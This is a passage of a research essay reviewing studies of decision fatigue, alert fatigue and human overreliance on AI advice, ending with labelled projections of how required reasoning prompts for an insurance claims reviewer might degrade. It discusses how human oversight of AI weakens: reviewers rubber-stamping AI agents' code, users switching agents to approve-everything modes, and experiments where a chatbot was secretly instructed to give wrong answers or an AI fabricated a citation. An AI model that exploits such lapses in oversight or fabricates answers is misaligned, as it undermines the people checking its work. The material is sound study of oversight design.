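Andersson and colleagues summarise the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if tiredness had no effect than if it had the expected effect.

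That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the second hypothesis predicts, and the researchers' model allowed for effects with a standard deviation of 10 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. A hypothesis that predicts very large effects will fit the data poorly whenever the true effect is small. If we instead expect effects of around 0.2 points, a rough recalculation for urgency late in the shift changes the Bayes factor from 22 to 1 against an effect to about 2 to 1 in favour. This is too weak to support decision fatigue, but it isn't evidence against it.

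The intervals in the table make it unlikely that urgency ratings rise by more than about 0.15 points late in a shift, which is roughly a twentieth of the original parole effect. They don't exclude a change as small as the Australian one for antibiotics. Because the outcomes are shifts in ratings, they also might not show that a nurse had become less accurate in both directions.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. People who call at midnight are probably sicker, and their local clinic is shut. A researcher who didn't account for this could easily have taken the rise as evidence of decision fatigue.

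An earlier Scottish study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a similar helpline. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, nurses made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. The Swedish comparison around breaks used nearly as many calls and found, if anything, the opposite.

### Busy periods

How much a professional has to handle at once may matter more than how long she has been at work, and that load can peak in the morning as easily as at the end of a shift. In a working paper on emergency departments, the economist Handel reports that the same physicians admit 28% more patients of the same kind under the heaviest mental load than under the lightest. Under heavy load, they also order more tests overall but fewer of the uncommon tests that target a particular illness.

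*Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) studied hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards. A doctor's number of patients may have mattered more than her number of days on duty, according to *‘Decision fatigue’ in hospitalists* in Today's Hospitalist. High patient numbers were linked to problems including unsuitable drugs and preventable low blood sugar, which are clearer signs of poor decisions than a shift in prescribing rates.

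Financial forecasts also have right answers. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an analysis of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. But analysts who issue many forecasts in a day have less time for each, so they could do worse without being tired.

### Too many alerts, or the same one too often?

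Alerts in medical records are closer to reasoning prompts than parole hearings are, because they interrupt a decision to get the person to reconsider it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite estimates that clinicians dismiss 49% to 96% of alerts.

The study tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time to sort, and useless alerts make the sorting harder. The other is desensitisation, which resembles habituation, in which people respond less to an alert because they have seen it before. Removing useless alerts should help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitisation.

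The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as an overdue vaccination, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician saw more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall, and the reminders are the better test.

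| Clinicians compared by | Reminders accepted, below the median | Reminders accepted, above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients' number of other illnesses | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about 26% of reminders and 32% of drug warnings for the typical clinician. (The abstract swaps the two.)

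After adjustment for other differences between clinicians, acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, adding reminders can reduce the number accepted. Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 24% of them, or 72 for every 100 visits. With a fourth reminder at each visit, she would accept about 17%, or 67 for every 100 visits, five fewer than before.

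However, the comparison is between clinicians with different averages. It doesn't follow one clinician as the number of reminders she sees changes, and low acceptance may be partly a cause of repeated reminders. Suppose two clinicians each see a patient who is due for a vaccination. One accepts the reminder at the first visit, the patient gets the vaccine, and the reminder stops. The other's patient doesn't want the vaccine, so she declines the reminder at three visits in a row. She has seen three reminders, accepted none, and has two repeats on her record, all without any effect of fatigue.

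The figures on repeated reminders fit this explanation. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed later instances for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. A patient's reason for refusing a vaccine in March, for example, probably still applies in June.

Clinicians who saw more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which also fits poorly with overload because the warnings should have added to the clutter. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this. If so, similar differences could have affected the other estimates.

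### What happened to new reminders

To test whether people become desensitised to alerts, the researchers followed six reminders from the month they first appeared. If they do, acceptance should start high and then fall. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because many patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

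This is weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and the analysis included only 46 clinicians. They were already getting thousands of reminders a year in the same format, so they may have learned to click past the box before any of these six appeared in it, a habit that new text wouldn't undo.

In a randomised study from 2012 that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors saw alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may lose interest in requests to recruit for someone else's study faster than in reminders about their own patients.

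Removing useless alerts can raise the acceptance rate even if people pay no more attention. In one hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before a clean-up of irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. The removal alone could explain this rise. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts out of 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they never accept, they will accept 7 out of 50, or 14%, without paying any more attention. To show that pharmacists had become more attentive, a researcher would have to compare their acceptance of the remaining alerts before and after the clean-up.

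Not all studies find that alert volume matters. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review and a later study in which systems with more alerts did not have higher override rates.

### The hour, the number or the usefulness

The evidence is weakest for an effect of the hour of the day. The studies that rely on it are the most exposed to changes in who turns up, and the Swedish study, which largely removed that problem, left room for only small effects. Ancker and colleagues' finding on workload doesn't settle whether the hour matters, because a clinician's total workload for the year doesn't show how she responds at five in the afternoon.

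The number of prompts or cases has a clearer effect when they compete for attention at the same time. Emergency physicians changed their decisions when they had a lot to handle at once, and clinicians accepted fewer reminders when several appeared at each visit. The number already handled seems to matter less. The Swedish nurses who had taken more than 20 extra calls rated callers almost the same as their colleagues did, though the parole judges became harsher with each case.

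Usefulness is probably the most important of the three. The estimate for repeated reminders is too uncertain to prove this, but Ancker and colleagues also cite research on alarms in other settings, where people respond less to alarms that are often false. One explanation is probability matching, in which people respond about as often as responding is useful. If one alert in five matters and a clinician responds to a fifth of them without reading closely, she will catch only a fifth of the important ones. She may be just as likely to do this early in the day as late.

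Reasoning prompts wouldn't pile up on the screen as those reminders did, because each decision would bring only one. But if the AI's recommendations are nearly always right, people will find that stopping to explain their reasoning almost never changes anything, and they could learn this well before they are tired.

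## Do people check AI advice less as a series of decisions goes on?

Someone who stops checking an AI's recommendations will accept its mistakes too. To test whether people check less as a series goes on, researchers have to include wrong recommendations at every stage and count how many people accept them. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*. They suspected that the long series in most studies of AI advice, often 20 to 50 tasks, were making people complacent.

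### Fifty biographies

The 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. Above each biography was a prediction from a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier very unlike the chatbots of 2026. The researchers sorted the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block, and randomised the order. Overreliance in a block is the share of participants who accepted its wrong prediction. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, and others did one block at a time. In each group, some also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction.

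Among people who worked in one session, fitted overreliance rose by 1.5 percentage points per block, from roughly 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Time per task fell by about 0.3 seconds with each biography, from 24 seconds to 10. Agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, started at about 71% among people who saw no explanations and rose by 0.2 percentage points per task, or about 11 points in all. With explanations, agreement started higher and rose more slowly, but neither difference was significant.

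People seem to have put in less effort, but they probably got more answers right. Only one prediction in five was wrong, so the 13-point rise in overreliance accounts for less than 3 points of the rise in overall agreement. The other 8 points or so must come from people accepting correct predictions more often. People who defer more to a system that is right 80% of the time can score higher overall while catching fewer of its errors.

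### One long session or ten short ones

Zhang and colleagues added the ten-session groups to isolate fatigue. These participants got a link to five biographies on WhatsApp, and after finishing them waited at least an hour for the next link. If tiredness causes the rise in overreliance, it should be smaller among people who rest after every five tasks. The regression gives these estimates:

| Group | Change per block | First block | Last block |
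|---|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanations | +1.5 points | 47% | 60% |
| One session, with explanations | +1.5 points | 47% | 60% |
| Ten sessions, no explanations | −0.5 points | 56% | 51% |
| Ten sessions, with explanations | +1.5 points | 58% | 71% |

In the ten-session groups, overreliance fell slightly among people who got no explanations and rose among the others as fast as in the single session. It's hard to see why rest would help only people who got no explanations, and the difference may well be noise. Each group had about a dozen people, so one person changing one answer moves a block's figure by about 8 points. The researchers advise caution about the interaction because the sample was so small. They also decided which interactions to include after looking at the data, which makes a chance result more likely. Three groups have the same slope in the table because the model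 has a separate slope only for the fourth.

The ten-session groups also started about 11 points higher, which is the opposite of the effect expected from rest. But a few very trusting people could have raised the figures for all ten blocks, and the regression treats the blocks as independent evidence. When the researchers compared people instead of blocks, the difference between the one-session and ten-session groups was not significant.

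The breaks may not have worked as intended. Participants complained about the number of sessions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that ten interruptions were about as annoying as one long session. The ten-session groups took longer per biography but sped up more, from about 51 seconds to 26. The researchers think these participants may have been slower because they used their phones.

The other likely cause is growing trust, which rest wouldn't remove. After ten biographies, a participant has seen the AI make eight correct predictions, many of them easy to confirm. She may reasonably decide to read the next biography less closely, and she will still remember the AI's record after an hour's break. Trust can therefore explain the rise in a single session as well as tiredness can, and it better explains the rise in the ten-session group that received explanations. It doesn't explain the fall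 in the other ten-session group.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) later summarized the experiment as showing that overreliance increased even when people had only short interactions spread over a longer period. This overstates the original result, because overreliance increased in only one of the two groups with short sessions.

Measuring people's trust in the AI during the series would help separate the two causes. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision. If people with the same level of trust accept more wrong advice late in a series than early on, something other than trust must be responsible. But these participants also learn after each decision whether they and the AI were right, which makes their trust more accurate than it would be in many jobs.

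### Experiments without a rise

Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, had 216 people in the UK, more than four times as many as in the biography experiment, diagnose heart disease and predict football results with advice from a machine-learning model. Participants got no feedback that could have taught them how good the advice was, and the researchers found no trend in how much they relied on it over the series. However, the researchers measured reliance on right and wrong advice together, so they could have missed a change in how people responded to wrong advice.

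People's rates of overreliance were also stable throughout the experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which treats overreliance as a personal trait. The researchers found only marginal links with personality, so they couldn't predict who would overrely. If some people accept nearly everything from the start and others keep checking, the average rate of overreliance across a series of decisions depends more on who takes part than on how long the series is.

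How a system presents its advice may also affect the trend. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares an earlier and a later phase of an experiment with several interfaces. People who saw how confident the AI was became better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Reliance hardly changed among those who got written explanations. Experience may make people more selective only if they have a usable sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong.

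### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The researchers simulated the AI and decided in advance when it would be wrong, about a quarter of the time.

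The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing, while people who had no AI found it 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with both kinds of design. People who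 did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less.

Each person answered 26 questions but used a given design for only 13, and only three of those came with wrong advice. The 48% is an average over the session, so we can't tell whether the benefit lasted. Overreliance might have been 48% on each of the three errors, or it might have risen from 36% on the first to 48% on the second and 60% on the third (invented figures with the same average). If it rose like that, the benefit had almost gone after 13 questions.

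None of the three designs had people give a reason, either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites what appears to be this study as showing that people overrely less when they must consider why the AI might be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test that, though it would be closer to a reasoning prompt.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing generally helped such people less.

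Very few experiments report results by position in the series. Among those described here, only the one by Zhang and colleagues gives the share of people who accepted wrong advice at each stage. No known study from 2025 or 2026 does this for a forcing design, whether by trial, day or week. It is therefore unknown whether such designs keep working after the first few dozen decisions, or whether people learn to wait out the delay and type any first answer. Participants in Kornowicz and Thommes's study also had to answer before seeing the advice, and their reliance on it stayed steady. This is a small hint that forcing designs might keep working, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so the steady reliance could have other causes.

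### Paying people to notice mistakes

If people stop checking because it seems unrewarding, a reward should make them check more. Shaw and Nave tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), part of their research on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and the option of consulting a chatbot, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, so its error rate doesn't measure how often AI systems make such mistakes.

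In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who could use it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, roughly half got 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those given rewards and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were more selective rather than more suspicious of the chatbot overall.

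The rewards and feedback also raised people's success rate on the puzzles they did alone, from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was wrong, the success rate rose from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points in the ordinary group and 19 in the rewarded group. These gaps are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle alone, but there's no sign that the rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

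Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A reward alone may do little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and higher stakes did not significantly reduce the loss. The estimates are consistent with higher stakes recovering up to about 7 of those points.

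Results for each puzzle would also help here. If feedback teaches people that the chatbot is unreliable, they should reject more of its wrong answers by the seventh puzzle than at the first, while a reward should make them careful from the start. But the paper's main results are averages over the puzzles, and Shaw and Nave describe their experiments as a snapshot that can't show how repeated use changes people. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the next step was field studies in medicine, law and education.

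### People who review AI's work for months

People doing their own jobs may be more careful than participants in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated recommendations. The four that did not find it all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answers.

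*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study to follow individual reviewers. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over about seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller, from 30% to 37%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, because the halves are closer together in time. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

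Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. However, reviewers often comment because they have found something to fix, so if the code got better, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less. All the agents were updated by their makers during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

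Over the same period, approval of code written by humans in these projects fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But improvement in the agents would produce the same pattern. The typical size of a submission didn't change, which makes it less likely that the agents' later work was easier to review, but doesn't show how many errors it contained. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though most of that wait was probably time in a queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a more useful measure, which is whether people spend longer reviewing an agent's work when it is more complex.

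Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, suggest that experienced users supervise it differently from new users, but not necessarily less. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to a text by Anthropic that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of approving every step, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. The figures don't show how many errors they miss.

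Clinicians in one field study improved with practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' work during patient visits and gives a red warning when it finds a serious problem. The share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. The researchers conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, although some may have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool. Despite the overall improvement, the clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end, and had probably stopped paying attention.

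This tool draws attention to mistakes, whereas an AI that makes recommendations can be wrong without warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. People readily noticed errors that made a test fail but often missed errors that didn't, and they remained confident in their work. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said of an AI's repeated success, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers couldn't tell whether such renewed care lasts.

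## How would required reasoning prompts degrade over a workday of AI-assisted decisions?

No known study has measured how the quality of answers to required reasoning prompts declines over a workday of AI-assisted decisions, so this section offers a projection. The measured results below come from surveys, security warnings and peer review. The workday figures are calculated from assumed numbers.

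A reviewer at an insurance company might decide 60 claims a day. An AI system recommends paying, reducing or refusing each claim, and she must type a reason before the software accepts her decision. One morning she agrees to refuse a claim for a flooded kitchen and writes that the photos show months of corrosion around the pipe, which the policy doesn't cover. Late that afternoon she agrees to refuse another claim and writes "per policy". A reason is substantive here if it names a fact about the claim that supports the decision. "Per policy" isn't substantive because it would fit thousands of claims.

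### Sixty reasons in one day

Suppose she has an 85% chance of giving a substantive reason at the first prompt, and each earlier prompt multiplies the odds by 0.98. The starting odds are 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67 to 1. After 60 prompts they are

5.67 × 0.98⁶⁰ = 5.67 × 0.298 = 1.69

and odds of 1.69 to 1 are a chance of 1.69 / 2.69, or about 63%. With a multiplier of 0.95, the odds fall to 0.26 and the chance to about 21%.

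| Multiplier | First prompt | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 | After 60 | Substantive reasons that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 85% | 82% | 79% | 72% | 63% | 45 of 60 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 77% | 67% | 42% | 21% | 33 of 60 |

The two multipliers give almost the same results at first. A company that tested the prompt on ten claims per person would see 82% or 77%, and would need about 1,000 people in each group to distinguish those figures reliably if each person contributed one reason. But by the end of the day, one reviewer would still be explaining most of her decisions, while the other would have nearly stopped.

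Both multipliers are assumptions, and no survey comes close to 60 prompts. Behr and colleagues measured a steeper loss, a multiplier of 0.883, but over at most five earlier probes. At that rate, the reviewer would give a substantive reason 32% of the time after 20 prompts and less than 1% of the time by the end of the day. This is probably too pessimistic. Neuert and Lenzner's longest version had 21 probes, and at least 72% of people wrote some kind of answer to each probe the researchers analysed. The loss may therefore slow as prompts accumulate, in which case no single multiplier describes the whole day.

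### From Monday to Friday

A decline in answer quality over Monday could come from tiredness, habituation or learned shortcuts, and each would produce a different pattern over the week. A night's sleep should relieve tiredness, but the reviewer would still remember shortcuts on Tuesday, such as knowing that the software accepts "consistent with policy terms". If she has habituated to seeing the same prompt each time, she will pay it more attention after a night away, but not as much as at first.

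The table shows her chance of giving a substantive reason at the start and end of each day if only one of these causes is at work. On Monday, the chance falls from 85% to 63% in every row.

| Cause | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | 85% → 63% | 85% → 63% | 85% → 63% | 85% → 63% | 85% → 63% |
| Habituation | 85% → 63% | 76% → 48% | 70% → 40% | 66% → 37% | 65% → 35% |
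| Learned shortcuts | 85% → 63% | 63% → 63% | 63% → 63% | 63% → 63% | 63% → 63% |

The habituation row assumes that she recovers half of the accumulated loss, measured in log-odds, each night. The last row assumes that she has found all her stock phrases by Monday evening. If she kept finding new ones, the values in that row would keep falling.

The figure of one half comes from an experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days and rated how serious warnings were. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief stops the eye makes on parts of an image. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

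Vance and colleagues found that, within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations on a warning each time it was repeated, a drop of 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. By the next morning they had regained 0.37, or about half. The recovery reportedly shrank as the week went on, but the test statistic for the eye movements corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so that result is weak. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed new software pictures every day, since a tired person should look less at new pictures too.

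Half of the warnings looked different each time they appeared, with a symbol, a red background or an animation. Attention to these fell about a third more slowly within a day. In a second, three-week experiment, people saw about five permission warnings a day as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing.

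Writing a sentence in response to a reasoning prompt takes more effort than glancing at a warning, so the rate of recovery could be quite different. Changing the prompt's appearance would also not stop reviewers from using stock phrases. A reviewer might notice a red box and still type "consistent with policy terms" into it. A new question, such as what in the file counts most against the recommendation, would make that phrase useless for a while.

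Tiredness has the weakest support of the three causes. The Swedish nurses' ratings stayed steady late in their shifts, and among the Belgian students, the extra carelessness that came with frequent prompts grew from day to day but not within each day.

Software developers, who approve many actions by AI agents, describe something closer to habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Other users stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of them the user had switched to a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. We can't estimate from reports of trouble how common this is among all users,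 but the setting stays on once a user has chosen it.

The quality of the claims reviewer's answers will therefore most likely fall over the first days or weeks, and sleep will only partly restore it. A manager who looks only for a late-afternoon slump could miss this decline.

### What repetition at work changes

A survey respondent usually sees a probe once, while the reviewer sees the same prompt 300 times a week and has answered it 1,200 times after 20 working days. The code reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues are the nearest available case of people writing comments on AI work for months. They wrote 18.6 words per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 13.5 in the last. The number of comments per review also fell, so the average comment shrank only from about 18 words to 17. Most of the decline therefore came from people making fewer comments, and very little from shorter ones.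 Reviewers can't leave a required prompt blank, so the same loss of interest would have to show up in what they write.

She also can't drop out, whereas 18% of the people who started Neuert and Lenzner's longer version did. If they had been forced to stay and had typed nothing useful, about 58% of answers would have been usable instead of 71%.

On the other hand, somebody at work may read the reasons, as colleagues may read a clinician's justifications. But twenty reviewers would produce 1,200 reasons a day, and a supervisor who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than six and a half hours. She could read only a sample, and if reviewers never hear back about a bad reason, they will probably conclude that she reads none of them.

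### Reasons that an AI writes

The reviewer could also paste the claim into a chatbot and ask for two sentences supporting the decision. The result would mention the corroded pipe and the policy exclusion, and count as substantive. The share of substantive reasons could then rise to nearly 100% while she stopped thinking about the claims, so the figures of 63% and 21% apply only to reasons she writes herself.

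In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested whether people turn to AI because they have too many questions to answer. They ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Fifty people got a 5-minute version, and another 50 got a 10-minute version with eight more multiple-choice questions and three more open ones, at the same hourly rate. The researchers suspected participants of using a language model if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, if they pasted something for every open question, or if they admitted it.

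Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of people (four) for AI use in the 5-minute survey and 2% (one) in the 10-minute survey. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points less use in the longer survey to 4 points more. A large increase in the longer survey is therefore unlikely, but ten minutes is weak evidence about a full working day. Xu and Malkin suspect that a very long survey with many open questions that people can't skip would tempt even well-meaning respondents to use AI. The claims reviewer's job fits that description well.

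The website mattered far more than the survey's length. On Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, 84% of the people who took the 5-minute survey were flagged for suspected AI use. Suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and raters found them more detailed and polished. However, 41 of the 46 people flagged in the main groups came from Mechanical Turk, so this is nearly a comparison of the two websites. Even so, checks that look for short or hasty answers probably won't catch a chatbot's.

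With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people may still have used a language model, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. An employer who blocked pasting into the box where employees give their reasons might also get poor answers, such as "per policy".

The best evidence from professional work comes from peer review, where researchers must justify their opinion of a paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received more than 24,000 papers. They compared a complete ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

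In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a language model anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it didn't allow. People who thought some of their use might have been inappropriate commonly cited too many papers to review, too little time and uncertainty about the rules. The true numbers may be higher, because a detection program classified only 52% of reviews written under the ban as human-written. Such programs often flag text that a person wrote and a language model polished, but the ban covered polishing too.

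The looser policy made reviews 5.5% to 7.7% longer. The senior researchers who oversaw the reviews rated their quality slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the share of papers accepted was almost the same under both policies. These results are reassuring about limited help with wording, but they also suggest that a lack of thought may be hard to spot from the text, since more AI use came with longer and slightly better-rated reviews. The effect of using a language model could be larger than these differences, because the experiment compared policies rather than users with non-users, and many people broke the rules under both.

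Knowing that a respected colleague will read a text doesn't seem to be enough to deter people from having AI write it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes another conference, ICLR 2026, which prohibited AI-generated reviews and showed reviewers' names to senior researchers in their field. Detection software still classified over 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. According to PYMNTS, two US federal judges also confirmed that AI-generated material had appeared in decisions that bypassed their chambers' normal review.

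People may resist this more when they expect to defend the text. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work. When the issue was whether they could stand behind a piece of work, people more often described protecting that ability, for instance by checking citations, than giving it up. Of the accounts about how much attention people had paid, 65% described letting AI obscure it and 14.5% described resisting. Case reviews were one of the main settings. Attention came up in only 9.4% of the interviews (about 118), so the percentages are rough.

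When a reviewer types a reason for a claim, she shows that she is paying attention and makes a statement she may have to defend. If nobody ever asks her about it, she will probably come to treat it only as a sign of attention. She is also unlikely to mention using the chatbot. Kim and colleagues cite a study with 48,340 respondents in which more than half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

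### Asking less often

The company could prompt the reviewer on every claim, on a random fifth of them, or only on claims the AI marks as doubtful. Suppose the AI is wrong on 6 of the 60 claims, spread evenly over the day, and marks 12 claims as doubtful, including 4 of the 6 errors. Suppose also that the reviewer catches half of the errors on claims where she gives a substantive reason, and none of the others. Giving a reason takes about 40 seconds, as it did in Neuert and Lenzner's survey.

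| Prompt on | Prompts a day | Time spent | Errors that get a prompt | Errors caught, multiplier 0.98 | Errors caught, multiplier 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 60 | 40 minutes | 6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| A random fifth | 12 | 8 minutes | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubtful claims | 12 | 8 minutes | 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Prompting every claim takes the most time and produces the most stock phrases, but in this example it catches at least as many errors as the alternatives. With the steeper decline, it catches no more errors than prompting only the doubtful claims, and takes five times the effort. The habit may also make her less likely to notice anything unusual in the prompt. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, showing a dialog box more frequently cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its text to a third.

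Prompting on a random fifth of claims looks poor in the table because four out of five errors get no prompt, but that calculation leaves out a possible benefit. If the prompt appears only after she has accepted or rejected the recommendation, she can't know which claims she will have to explain, and may look at all of them more carefully. Marking the chosen claims in advance would remove this benefit. Random prompts also give an auditor a fair sample of reasons, which prompts on doubtful claims can't do.

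Prompting only on doubtful claims depends on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its errors. If the 12 marked claims included only 2 of the 6 errors, she would catch about 0.8 errors a day instead of 1.7. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version called selective friction, in which a yellow flag appears when a model's uncertainty falls within a set range. The proposal assumes that the uncertainty estimates are accurate and that people have learned what the flag means. Even then, a claim without a flag may look safe, so she might check the AI's confident mistakes less than she would without flags.

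Companies that make AI agents are already moving in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending people only the uncertain or higher-impact actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Considering impact as well as uncertainty would also be useful for insurance claims, since the company may want the reviewer to give a reason for refusing a family's claim for a burned house even if the AI is certain.

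Requiring a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI would produce few prompts, but it would lack the advantage of the antibiotic prompt. The reviewer would avoid typing by accepting everything, including the AI's mistakes.

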